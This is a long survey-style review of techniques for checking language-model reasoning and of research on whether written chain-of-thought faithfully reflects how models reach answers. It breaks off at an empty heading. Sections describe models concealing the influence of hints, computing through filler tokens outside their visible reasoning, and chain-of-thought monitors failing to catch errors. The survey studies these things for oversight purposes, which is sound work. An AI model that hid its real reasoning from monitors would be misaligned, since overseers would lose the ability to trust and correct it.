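On MATH-500, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models gained only 1.1 points because they were already close to a perfect score, while the others gained 3.5. Weighting votes by confidence did not do significantly better than plain voting in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

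*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also found that gains level off early on recent models, and that accuracy sometimes falls at high sample counts. It attributes the fall to noise on problems the models could already solve. The fall seems more likely to come from problems where the most common answer is wrong, since extra votes shouldn't hurt where the right answer is already the most common.

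### Checking a draft

A check can replace a wrong answer with a right one or a right answer with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls the first a rescue and the second a regression. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of questions. If a model starts at 95% accuracy, a check that fixes every wrong answer but makes one in ten right answers wrong will lower its accuracy.

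**Self-Refine** (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to write a draft, criticise it, and rewrite it using the criticism. The model repeats the last two steps up to four times, with all earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt. In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The model recommends the formula n(n + 1)/2 in its feedback and uses it in the next version.

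On a dialogue task, judges preferred GPT-4's refined reply over its first draft in 74.6% of comparisons. On mathematics, its accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The model couldn't detect its own mistakes, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. Accuracy rose by more than five points when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong.

**Chain-of-Verification**, from Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, is for factual errors. Asked for politicians born in New York, a model might include Hillary Clinton in its list. The method then proceeds as follows:

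1. The model reads its draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
2. It answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft. Here the answer is Chicago.
3. It writes a new list using those answers, and leaves Clinton out.

Hiding the draft matters because a model tends to repeat an error it can see. When Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, 17% of the names were correct. Checking the list raised this to 29% with the draft in view and 36% with it hidden. The model answered about 70% of questions about individual names correctly, so it could often recall facts it had failed to use when writing the list. Yes-or-no checking questions worked less well than open ones, apparently because models tend to agree with the claim in the question.

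The final lists were more accurate partly because they were shorter. The average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. A model can't leave out part of the answer to an arithmetic problem the way it can leave a doubtful name off a list.

*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes **backward self-verification** for problems with numbers. The model samples several candidate answers, and software turns each into a new problem with one of the original numbers missing. For the candidate 29, the new problem might be: "Maya buys X boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. She has 29 left. What is X?" The model should recover the original number, 3. If the candidate were 31, Maya would have to have bought 38 pencils, which is not a whole number of boxes.

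Software hides each number in turn, repeats each check several times and scores the candidate:

score(a) = Σₚ Σᵣ 1(the model recovers number r on attempt p)

The method then picks the candidate with the highest score. This raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K from 60.8% to 65.1%. Plain voting reached 78.0%, and adding backward checks to the vote raised that only to 78.3%. The check also misses an error that the model makes both forwards and backwards. If the model thinks that Maya receives 7 pencils instead of giving them away, it answers 43, and working backwards from 43 under the same misreading gives 3 boxes.

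### Can models correct their own reasoning?

Many early reports of self-correction used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this affects results. When GPT-3.5 revised only its wrong answers, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Accuracy could not fall in this set-up because correct answers were never revised. When the model had to judge its own answers, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds of review. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, a net loss of 13 questions out of 200.

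In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days of yogurt would cost $75, but it reported a mistake when prompted to review its answer and find problems. More neutral wording lowered accuracy less. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question. The evidence that review lowers accuracy is therefore weaker for that model than the paper's title suggests, but no prompt raised accuracy.

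Huang and colleagues also compared methods using the same number of responses. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in total, scored 83.0%, while a vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. They traced one of Self-Refine's larger gains to the original prompt, which called for a text based on 20 to 30 given concepts but didn't clearly require all of them. With that requirement added, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and refining it lowered coverage to 75.1%.

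*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite position, that models can correct themselves without outside feedback. The Chain-of-Verification results are easier to reconcile with those of Huang and colleagues, because the two involve different kinds of checking. In Chain-of-Verification, the model checks a list by answering simpler questions, such as where a person was born, without seeing the draft. When a model reviews its answer to a word problem, it usually has to solve the same problem again with its first attempt in view.

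Reasoning models check their work without a separate prompt, but the checks seldom change the answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, analysed 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used another model to find every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, and compared each answer with the next. The reasoning model kept its answer more than 90% of the time. Changes from wrong to right were mostly less than 2% of cases.

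The reasoning after the first answer took between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. That is a small gain for that many tokens, though better than the losses Huang and colleagues found. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones. Kang and colleagues didn't count corrections made before the first complete answer, so a model that writes 3 × 12 = 38, notices the error and then reaches the correct answer, 29, would count as right on the first try.

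The pattern was similar when ordinary models were trained on reasoning that contained either one candidate answer or six. Models trained on six scored about four points higher, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers.

*EDGE-GRPO* (2025) forced models to reconsider their wrong answers, and most models corrected fewer than 5% of them. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did somewhat better but stayed below 10%. The low figures partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, since the models had already failed them once. Both papers tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current models may correct themselves more often.

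Huang and colleagues recommended using outside feedback when available, such as the result of running a program or a search. A failed test shows that a program is wrong even if the model cannot identify the error.

### Searching through partial solutions

Voting and checking both start from complete solutions. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had the model judge partial ones, so that it could abandon a bad start early. Their main test was Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search runs like this:

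1. **Propose.** The model lists possible first steps. One is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. **Score.** The model rates each result as sure, maybe or impossible to turn into 24. It does this three times for each one.
3. **Expand.** Software keeps the five best partial solutions and asks the model for next steps from each. From 4, 4 and 10, one is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6.
4. **Repeat.** The third step is 4 × 6 = 24.

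GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 fairly hard games with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. About 60% of the ordinary chains had failed after the first step, for example by adding two numbers that should have been subtracted. Voting over 100 chains per game solved 9%. At least one of the 100 chains was right in 49% of games, so even a perfect way of choosing among them would have solved fewer games than Tree of Thoughts.

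Keeping the five best options open avoids the need to backtrack. For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a different search that follows the most promising word until some remaining clue looks impossible to solve, then backtracks and tries another. It filled in 60% of words correctly, compared with 20% when it couldn't backtrack. The scoring was imperfect. For example, GPT-4 rejected the correct word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda".

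Search helped much less on ordinary word problems. On 100 questions from GSM8K, Tree of Thoughts scored 90% and chain-of-thought prompting scored 86%. Search also depended on good proposals. In Game of 24, it solved 64% of puzzles when GPT-4 proposed steps and GPT-3.5 scored them, but only 31% when the models switched roles.

*Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) added a step that merges results from different branches, such as the sorted pieces of a long list of digits. Ordinary code scores each result by counting adjacent digits in the wrong order and digits that are missing or extra. If the input is 3, 1, 1 and the output is 1, 3, the error is 1 because one digit is missing. The code keeps the best version of each piece before merging.

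When GPT-3.5 sorted lists of 128 digits, Graph of Thoughts had a median error about 62% lower than Tree of Thoughts and cost over 31% less. With 32 digits, it was barely better than one of the two tree searches tested. Besta and colleagues attribute the advantage to both splitting the task and merging the results, so the comparison doesn't show how much merging contributes. A person also has to write the plan for splitting and merging in advance, which is easy for sorting but not for most questions.

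The methods need very different numbers of model calls:

| Method | Calls for one question | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 40 in the main tests | One for each chain |
| Self-Refine | Up to 9 | A draft, then up to four rounds of feedback and rewriting |
| Chain-of-Verification | 13 with ten check questions | Draft, plan, final version and one for each question |
| Backward self-verification | 21 for the five pencil samples | Five samples, four rewritten as statements, and 12 checks if each runs once |
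| Tree of Thoughts | 220 to 280 in Game of 24 | Proposing steps and scoring the results |
| Graph of Thoughts | Depends on the plan; 36 for a list split into four pieces, with five versions of each sort and merge | One to split the list, 20 to sort the pieces and 15 to merge them in pairs |

The higher figure for Tree of Thoughts comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which counts four calls for each of about 70 partial solutions. But a single call proposes several steps, so the whole search needs only 11 proposal calls and 210 scoring calls, or about 220 in total. Most of these calls are short, and Yao and colleagues report that the search generated about as much text as 100 ordinary chains.

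### What "verification" can mean

Verifying a chain of thought can mean showing that its answer is right, that its steps are valid, or that the steps produced the answer. Asked for 3 × 12 − 7, a model might write 3 × 12 = 38 and then 38 − 7 = 29. The answer is right, but both steps are wrong. Even when both steps are correct, the model may have worked out 29 directly from the question, without using the steps.

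Self-consistency and backward self-verification test only the final answer. Voting ignores the reasoning, so the chain containing 38 counts as much towards 29 as a sound chain does. Backward checks test only whether 29 fits the facts in the question. The other methods also examine what comes before the answer. In Self-Refine, the model can criticise a particular step, while Chain-of-Verification tests separate claims in a draft, and Tree of Thoughts scores each partial solution by whether it can still lead to 24.

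None of these methods tests whether the written steps produced the answer. Yao and colleagues write that sampling more chains can make the output decision "more faithful", but they seem to mean more reliable. That is a separate question from whether self-consistency makes the reasoning itself more faithful.

Search ensures that the model uses some written results. In Game of 24, the software passes only the remaining numbers to the next call, so after 13 − 9 = 4 the model has to continue from 4, 4 and 10. The software enforces this dependence only between calls. Within a single call, the model may rate a position "sure" for reasons it doesn't write down.

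## What does it mean for written reasoning to be faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They wrote two years before chain-of-thought prompting was named, but their distinction applies directly to it. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

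People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Suppose software highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlighted text had no effect on the answers.

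Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests that compare an explanation with the correct solution. An explanation should be able to account for a wrong answer just as well as a right one, and the correct solution shows only how the model should have reasoned.

Different calculations can give the same answer, as 3 × 12 − 7 and 12 + 12 + 12 − 7 do. Many existing tests of faithfulness nevertheless rely on the doubtful assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. One such test measures simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's answers after reading its explanation.

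An explanation leaves out some of the process it describes, so a determined researcher can nearly always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the process. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or for particular kinds of input, but they leave open how to do this.

### Valid steps and faithful steps

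Written steps can be valid or faithful without being both. The table shows four ways a model might handle the question about Maya's pencils.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid steps** | The model writes 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 7 = 29, and uses the 36 to reach 29. | The prompt mentions that a teacher got 29. The model settles on 29 because of this, then writes the same two lines before giving it as the answer. |
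| **Invalid steps** | The model writes 3 × 12 = 38, subtracts 7 from the 38 and answers 31. | The model writes 3 × 12 = 38, but works out the answer from the question and gives 29. |

The two sets of valid steps are identical, so a reader can't tell which is faithful. The faithful, invalid steps lead to a wrong answer, but they show a developer exactly where the model went wrong.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for short chains of expressions, such as 3 × 12 − 7, then 36 − 7, then 29. A definition based on consistency compares the model's chain with the correct one, so it can't separate real step-by-step reasoning from post-hoc rationalisation. A definition based on intervention replaces the middle expression with one that doesn't match the question, such as 38 − 7, and tests whether the final answer follows the question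 or the altered step. Under this definition, a perfectly faithful model must still get its written steps right as well as follow them.

### How the surveys use the word

Yu and colleagues call reasoning faithful if the model accurately derives its answer from the written steps. They add that this definition doesn't cover how the model got the steps from the question. Suppose a user says the answer is probably 31 and, to reach it, the model writes 3 × 12 = 38 and then subtracts 7. The answer does come from the steps, but a reader can't tell from them why the model wrote 38. Program-aided reasoning has the same gap, because the interpreter guarantees only that the answer comes from the program.

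Chu and colleagues use "faithful" in two ways. When discussing verification, they treat factual errors and "faithful errors" as separate kinds of hallucination. Later, they give factual errors and inconsistent reasoning as examples of unfaithful reasoning, and suggest retrieving documents to fix the factual errors. Retrieval can make the written steps more accurate, but it doesn't make the model use those steps to reach its answer.

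More recent surveys tend to define faithfulness more carefully, but they don't always keep to the definition. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats hallucination separately and defines faithfulness much as Jacovi and Goldberg do. But it includes two measures of faithfulness that label solutions by correctness. In one, from Xu and colleagues, a solution is faithful if the steps and the answer are both correct, unfaithful if only the answer is correct, and false if the answer is wrong. In the other, a solution is faithful if the steps and the answer are both correct or both incorrect.

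The next table applies these standards to the four cases.

| Standard | Valid steps, used | Valid steps, answer from hint | Invalid steps, used | Invalid steps, not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and Goldberg | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Yu and colleagues | Faithful | Unfaithful | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Chu and colleagues, later usage | No error | No error | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
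| Xu and colleagues | Faithful | Faithful | False | Unfaithful |
| Steps and answer both right or both wrong | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful | Unfaithful |

No standard based on correctness reveals that a model took its answer from a hint, which is when a reader is most likely to be misled.

The surveys from 2026 are also divided. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses "unfaithfulness" for a mismatch between the written reasoning and the model's actual decision process. Anand and colleagues say that chain-of-thought reasoning can't guarantee correctness or faithfulness, which they treat as separate, but they list inconsistencies and invented justifications alongside post-hoc rationalisations, although only the last of these is unfaithful by definition.

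*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* groups similar failures under faithful reasoning. In one example, a model recalls that 7 × 8 = 56 but presents the "spurious derivation" 7 × 7 + 7 = 56. The arithmetic is correct, so the derivation is spurious only because the model didn't use it. In another, the model correctly calculates a side of a right-angled triangle but cites a non-existent "Cosine Square Theorem". The name is wrong, but the model may well have used the calculation it wrote.

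### The causal picture

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithfulness by the route that information takes to the answer. In the notation used earlier, where T is the prompt, Q the question, R the written reasoning and A the answer, there are two routes:

- through the reasoning: (T, Q) → R → A
- directly: (T, Q) → A

In faithful reasoning, everything in the input that matters to the answer goes through R. The direct route is a shortcut, and a model can take it whatever it writes. Jia and colleagues set three conditions:

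- **Sufficiency:** H(A | R) is low. H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for disagreement between samples. The condition means that someone who has only the reasoning can tell what the answer will be.
- **Completeness:** I(T, Q; A | R) ≈ 0. This quantity is the mutual information between the input and the answer, given the reasoning. It equals H(A | R) − H(A | T, Q, R), the amount of uncertainty that reading the input would still remove.
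- **Necessity:** A depends causally on R, so changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Suppose the model always writes the two valid lines about Maya's pencils. In half the prompts, a user suggests 31, and the model answers 31 despite what it has written. In the other half, it answers 29. Someone who sees only the reasoning has an even chance of guessing the answer, so H(A | R) = ln 2, or about 0.69. Someone who also sees the prompt can predict the answer exactly, so the remaining entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 0.69. The reasoning is therefore incomplete, because the user's suggestion affected the answer but not the reasoning.

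Reasoning can meet one condition and fail another:

- **Sufficient but not necessary.** The model writes valid steps ending in 29 but gets its answer directly from the question. The text is enough to predict 29, but if a researcher changed the 36 to 38, the model would still answer 29.
- **Necessary but not complete.** The user mentions liking round numbers. The model reaches 29 in writing and answers 30. If a researcher changed the written result to 41, the model would answer 40. The answer depends on the reasoning, but also on a remark that the reasoning leaves out.
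- **Complete but not sufficient.** The model writes "Let me work this out" and then picks a number at random. The input doesn't help to predict the answer, so it contains no information that the reasoning has missed.

Under Jia and colleagues' formulas, sufficiency guarantees completeness, although they call the three conditions logically independent. The mutual information can't be larger than H(A | R), so when H(A | R) is near zero, the mutual information must be too. The measured scores can still differ, because Jia and colleagues use a separate model to measure sufficiency. That model might assign high probability to 29 given the two valid lines, even when the first model outputs 31.

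None of the three conditions covers the step from the input to the reasoning. If a user's remark leads the model to write 3 × 12 = 38 and then subtract 7 from 38, the reasoning can meet all three. The written steps determine the answer, and changing them would change the answer. But the reader still doesn't learn that the remark influenced the reasoning, which is the gap Yu and colleagues described.

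To measure completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues block parts of the input while the model produces its answer. If blocking the prompt changes the answer a lot, the model was probably using the direct route from prompt to answer. They also calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the network's representation of each token, and compare the prompt's share of that sensitivity with the reasoning's share.

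Jia and colleagues checked these measures on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, and that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did so in 54.3%. The sufficiency and sensitivity measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the necessity measure based on blocking the reasoning ranked the two models in the wrong order. With only two models, a measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck. The team also used the causal picture to train models, aiming to close the direct route.

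### The case against reasoning as explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning alone is not enough to explain a model's answer. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret models. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

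Their definition requires that the steps be sound, that the answer depend on them, and that they disclose all the relevant causes. Of the four pencil cases, only the one in which the model used valid steps would qualify. Someone deciding whether to trust a medical diagnosis needs both sound reasoning and an accurate account of it. But this definition makes an accurate record of a mistake unfaithful, which goes against Jacovi and Goldberg's advice not to judge faithfulness by correctness.

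Barez and colleagues also define completeness differently from Jia and colleagues. In their example, a model has to find the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt includes a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model may copy this line into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. This reasoning could be complete by Jia and colleagues' definition, since the written 32 determines the answer, but Barez and colleagues consider it incomplete because it doesn't disclose where the 32 came from. Other researchers dispute whether leaving out a hint is enough to make reasoning unfaithful.

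Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning can be unfaithful because a network computes in parallel but writes in sequence. To solve 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise 24 from the multiplication table for 8 and do the division, all at once, but the text usually describes only one of these routes. Pan and colleagues give the same explanation and call written reasoning a "lossy projection" of the model's internal states. Both papers draw on a 2024 study of a small Llama-2 model by Dutta and colleagues, so they aren't independent support for this explanation. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such findings may not carry over to larger models.

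Parallel computation makes a full written account impractical, but an account can leave out minor routes and still describe the main one correctly. Barez and colleagues accept this in part, since they don't require the text to match the computation step for step. The argument from parallel computation is therefore better support for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree than for the view that written reasoning is usually false.

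Parallel routes also make necessity harder to test. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still answers √144 = 12 after researchers delete the step 144 = 12 × 12, and conclude that it wasn't relying on that step. But they cite evidence that when one route is blocked, another can take over. The model might have used the written step when it was there and recalled the answer when it wasn't, so the unchanged answer shows only that the model could do without the step.

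Barez and colleagues warn that unfaithful reasoning, even when it is useful, can encourage too much trust and hide biases in how a model really decides. For example, a model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training but explain it with textbook medicine. The explanation can still be useful because a doctor can check it. The warning is strongest where the doctor can't check the diagnosis itself independently. If the doctor can, the explanation works as an argument for the diagnosis even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it.

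They also doubt that better models will solve the problem, and write that there is no evidence that training for better performance encourages faithful explanations. That claim seems too strong, because the paper cites a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints far more often than DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built on. Their more moderate practical advice is that people can keep using written reasoning to communicate, but should test whether it affects the answer before relying on it as an explanation.

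### Faithfulness and monitoring

Some developers want to read a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour, using a person or another model as a monitor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate four properties that people often run together:

| Property | What it means | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | An observer can read the reasoning | The developer hides or summarises it |
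| Mechanistic faithfulness | The reasoning reflects the internal computation | The steps are incomplete or written to fit the answer |
| Behavioural monitorability | A monitor can detect a particular behaviour | The information is there, but the monitor can't interpret it |
| Mechanistic localisability | Researchers can find a compact part of the network that controls the behaviour | The computation is spread out, or the method misses it |

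Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the reasoning. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable if a given kind of monitor detects it more accurately than a simple baseline on new cases.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues studied models that looked for security flaws in code. To test whether the written analysis reflected the computation, they suppressed a pattern of internal activity linked to identifying a flaw. This changed the verdict of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. Three OpenAI models then graded the same model's analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect, using the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. Their majority grade was right only 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time.

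In one case, all three accepted a claim that a hidden null character would make a program write past the end of its memory. The claim was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

The experiment shows that a monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant information. It is weaker evidence that faithful reasoning can be hard to monitor. The evidence that the reasoning was faithful is limited, since the effect on the verdicts was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

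In another experiment, factual questions included a false claim that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly identified whether the claim had changed the model's answer in all 22 test cases. But the monitor also had the correct answers, and a rule that used only the model's final answer did equally well, so the monitor didn't need the reasoning. In seven attempts, Li and colleagues failed to find a compact part of the network that controlled the claim's effect. About 73% of the reasoning texts they examined mentioned the expert, but a mention doesn't show how the claim affected the answer.

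Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which property they are claiming and which links between computation, reasoning, answer and monitor they have tested. Their example is a hypothetical university that wants to know whether false claims of authority change a tutoring model's answers. Their experiment supports using the monitor to flag affected answers in similar cases, but only for questions whose answers the university already knows. It does not justify presenting the written reasoning to students as an account of how the model reached its answer.

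## Does changing the written reasoning change the answer?

If a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, then editing the reasoning should sometimes change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests of this kind. Applied to Maya's pencils, they would work like this:

- **Early answering.** Software cuts the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and asks for the answer. If the model gives 29 even with all the reasoning removed, it didn't need the steps.
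- **Adding a mistake.** Another model rewrites one sentence to include an error, such as 3 × 12 = 46, and the original model continues from there. If it follows the text, it subtracts 7 from 46 and answers 39.
- **Paraphrasing.** Another model rewords the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the original model continues. Accuracy should fall if the exact wording carried hidden information.
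- **Filler.** Software replaces the reasoning with a row of dots. If the model does as well with dots as with real steps, the benefit came from extra computation and not from anything the steps said.

Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences.

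They summarised the first two tests with a score called the area over the curve. Let m(x) be the share of answers that match the original answer when a fraction x of the reasoning comes before the cut or the mistake. The score is

AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(x) dx

Suppose a model gives its original answer to the pencil question 60% of the time with no reasoning, 80% with the first of two sentences, and 100% with both. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.8 under the curve, so the score is 0.2. A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer.

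| Questions | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistake | Accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
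| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three datasets with the lowest rates. These rates don't track the gains in accuracy. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning without becoming much more accurate.

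Multiple-choice options make the mistake test less exact. When an error led to a result that wasn't among the options, the model often chose a nearby one. If the options for Maya's question were 8, 29 and 60, a model that followed the text to 39 might still pick 29, and the test would count this as ignoring the mistake. The test can also overstate the effect of a mistake, because the model samples the rest of its reasoning afresh and its answer can change by chance. This may partly explain why the mistake scores are higher than the early-answering scores on all eight sets.

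Paraphrasing made almost no difference to accuracy, which is evidence against the wording containing a hidden code. Filler didn't help on any of the eight sets, and long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two of them. Wei and colleagues had found a similar result with dots a year earlier.

### Filler in newer models

The earlier finding that filler does not improve accuracy no longer holds. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that filler could match a chain of thought on certain tasks, but noted that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common benchmarks. By late 2025, according to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler such as "1 2 3" raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when it had to answer without reasoning.

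*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports a larger effect in Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. With its reasoning suppressed, the model solved 28.7% of systems of equations. It solved 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25, although these figures cover only the 71% of attempts in which it wrote the filler as instructed. Filler placed before the question didn't help. That makes sense if the model uses the filler to work on the problem, because it reads tokens in order and can't work on a question it hasn't reached.

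The effect of filler also depends on its type. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 types on four-digit multiplication with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In one set-up, the model's accuracy was 90.6% without filler. Fibonacci numbers raised it by 1.5 percentage points, while lists of animals or fruits cut it to nearly zero, often because the model abandoned the short answer format. On a multi-step arithmetic task that the model almost always failed, none of the filler types helped.

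Some models can therefore perform calculations that help them answer while writing unrelated text. Even sound, relevant steps could then accompany a calculation that doesn't appear in them, though this doesn't show that models calculate this way during ordinary reasoning.

### Model size and accuracy

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, where they could control the difficulty, reasoning changed answers less often as models grew and as the sums got easier. They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most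 of these tasks, and suggested choosing a less capable model where faithfulness matters.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models: Llama 2, FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2, and a version of Pythia. In the Pythia models, answers also changed most at a middle size, but that size was 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. In Llama 2, the decline at larger sizes seemed to begin below 7 billion parameters, the smallest size available.

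They suspected that small models often repeated an answer only because they favoured a particular letter. To correct for this, they divided the original measure by a second one:

normalised unfaithfulness = U / N

U is the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter with and without reasoning. N is the share on which it picks the same letter before and after the options are reordered, both times without reasoning. Across models and tasks, accuracy was closely related to the normalised measure (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship) but not to the original measure (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues argue that a measure so closely tied to accuracy is too simple to capture faithfulness.

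Part of that correlation comes from the formula. On questions with four options, a model that always picks A has U = 1 and N = 1, so it scores 1. A model that always picks the right option also has U = 1, but after a random shuffle the right option keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so N = 0.25 and the model scores 4. Dividing by N raises the scores of accurate models whether or not they use their reasoning.

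A simpler calculation supports the criticism better. If a model is right with probability a without reasoning and b with it, both answers must be right, and therefore the same, at least a + b − 1 of the time. On ARC Easy, Anthropic's largest model was right 96% of the time either way, so reasoning could have changed at most 8% of its answers, however closely the model followed what it wrote. On AQuA, accuracy was 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, which add up to less than 100%, so there was no such limit. Much of the spread between tasks, and some of the decline with model size, may only reflect how many questions the model could answer without reasoning.

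### Interpreting an unchanged answer

Suppose a researcher changes 36 to 46 in the pencil example and the model still answers 29. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model ignored the text and worked out the answer from the question.
- It read the text, noticed the mistake and corrected it.
- It normally uses the written 36, but the question is so easy that it can manage without it.

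The original reasoning was irrelevant to the answer only in the first case. In the second, the model had to pay close attention to its reasoning to give the same answer as before.

Reasoning models often correct errors inserted into their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open-weight models, with up to 32 billion parameters, at five different points. The seven kinds of edit included wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. The main test used 600 competition mathematics problems. Each model continued its edited reasoning eight times, and a problem counted as recovered if at least five of the eight answers were right.

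The models recovered almost every time in most settings. In one case, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem. Expressions of doubt normally made up about 15% of sentences. They became much more frequent after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. But all nine models had already solved every problem, so these recovery rates probably don't apply to problems at the limit of a model's ability.

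When the researchers inserted the start of an unrelated chain of thought early in the reasoning on logic problems, adding the single word "Wait" after it raised the recovery rate by an average of 20.5 points. The models were clearly using the text, even though a test that only counted changed answers would have rated most of their reasoning as unnecessary.

Paraphrasing the reasoning caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, unlike in 2023. The paraphrased text sounded more confident, since only 6.8% of its sentences expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same style. Paraphrasing early in the reasoning shortened it by about 60% in several models. The wording therefore mattered, but probably because the confident version led the models to check their work less, rather than because the original wording contained a hidden code.

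### Interpreting a changed answer

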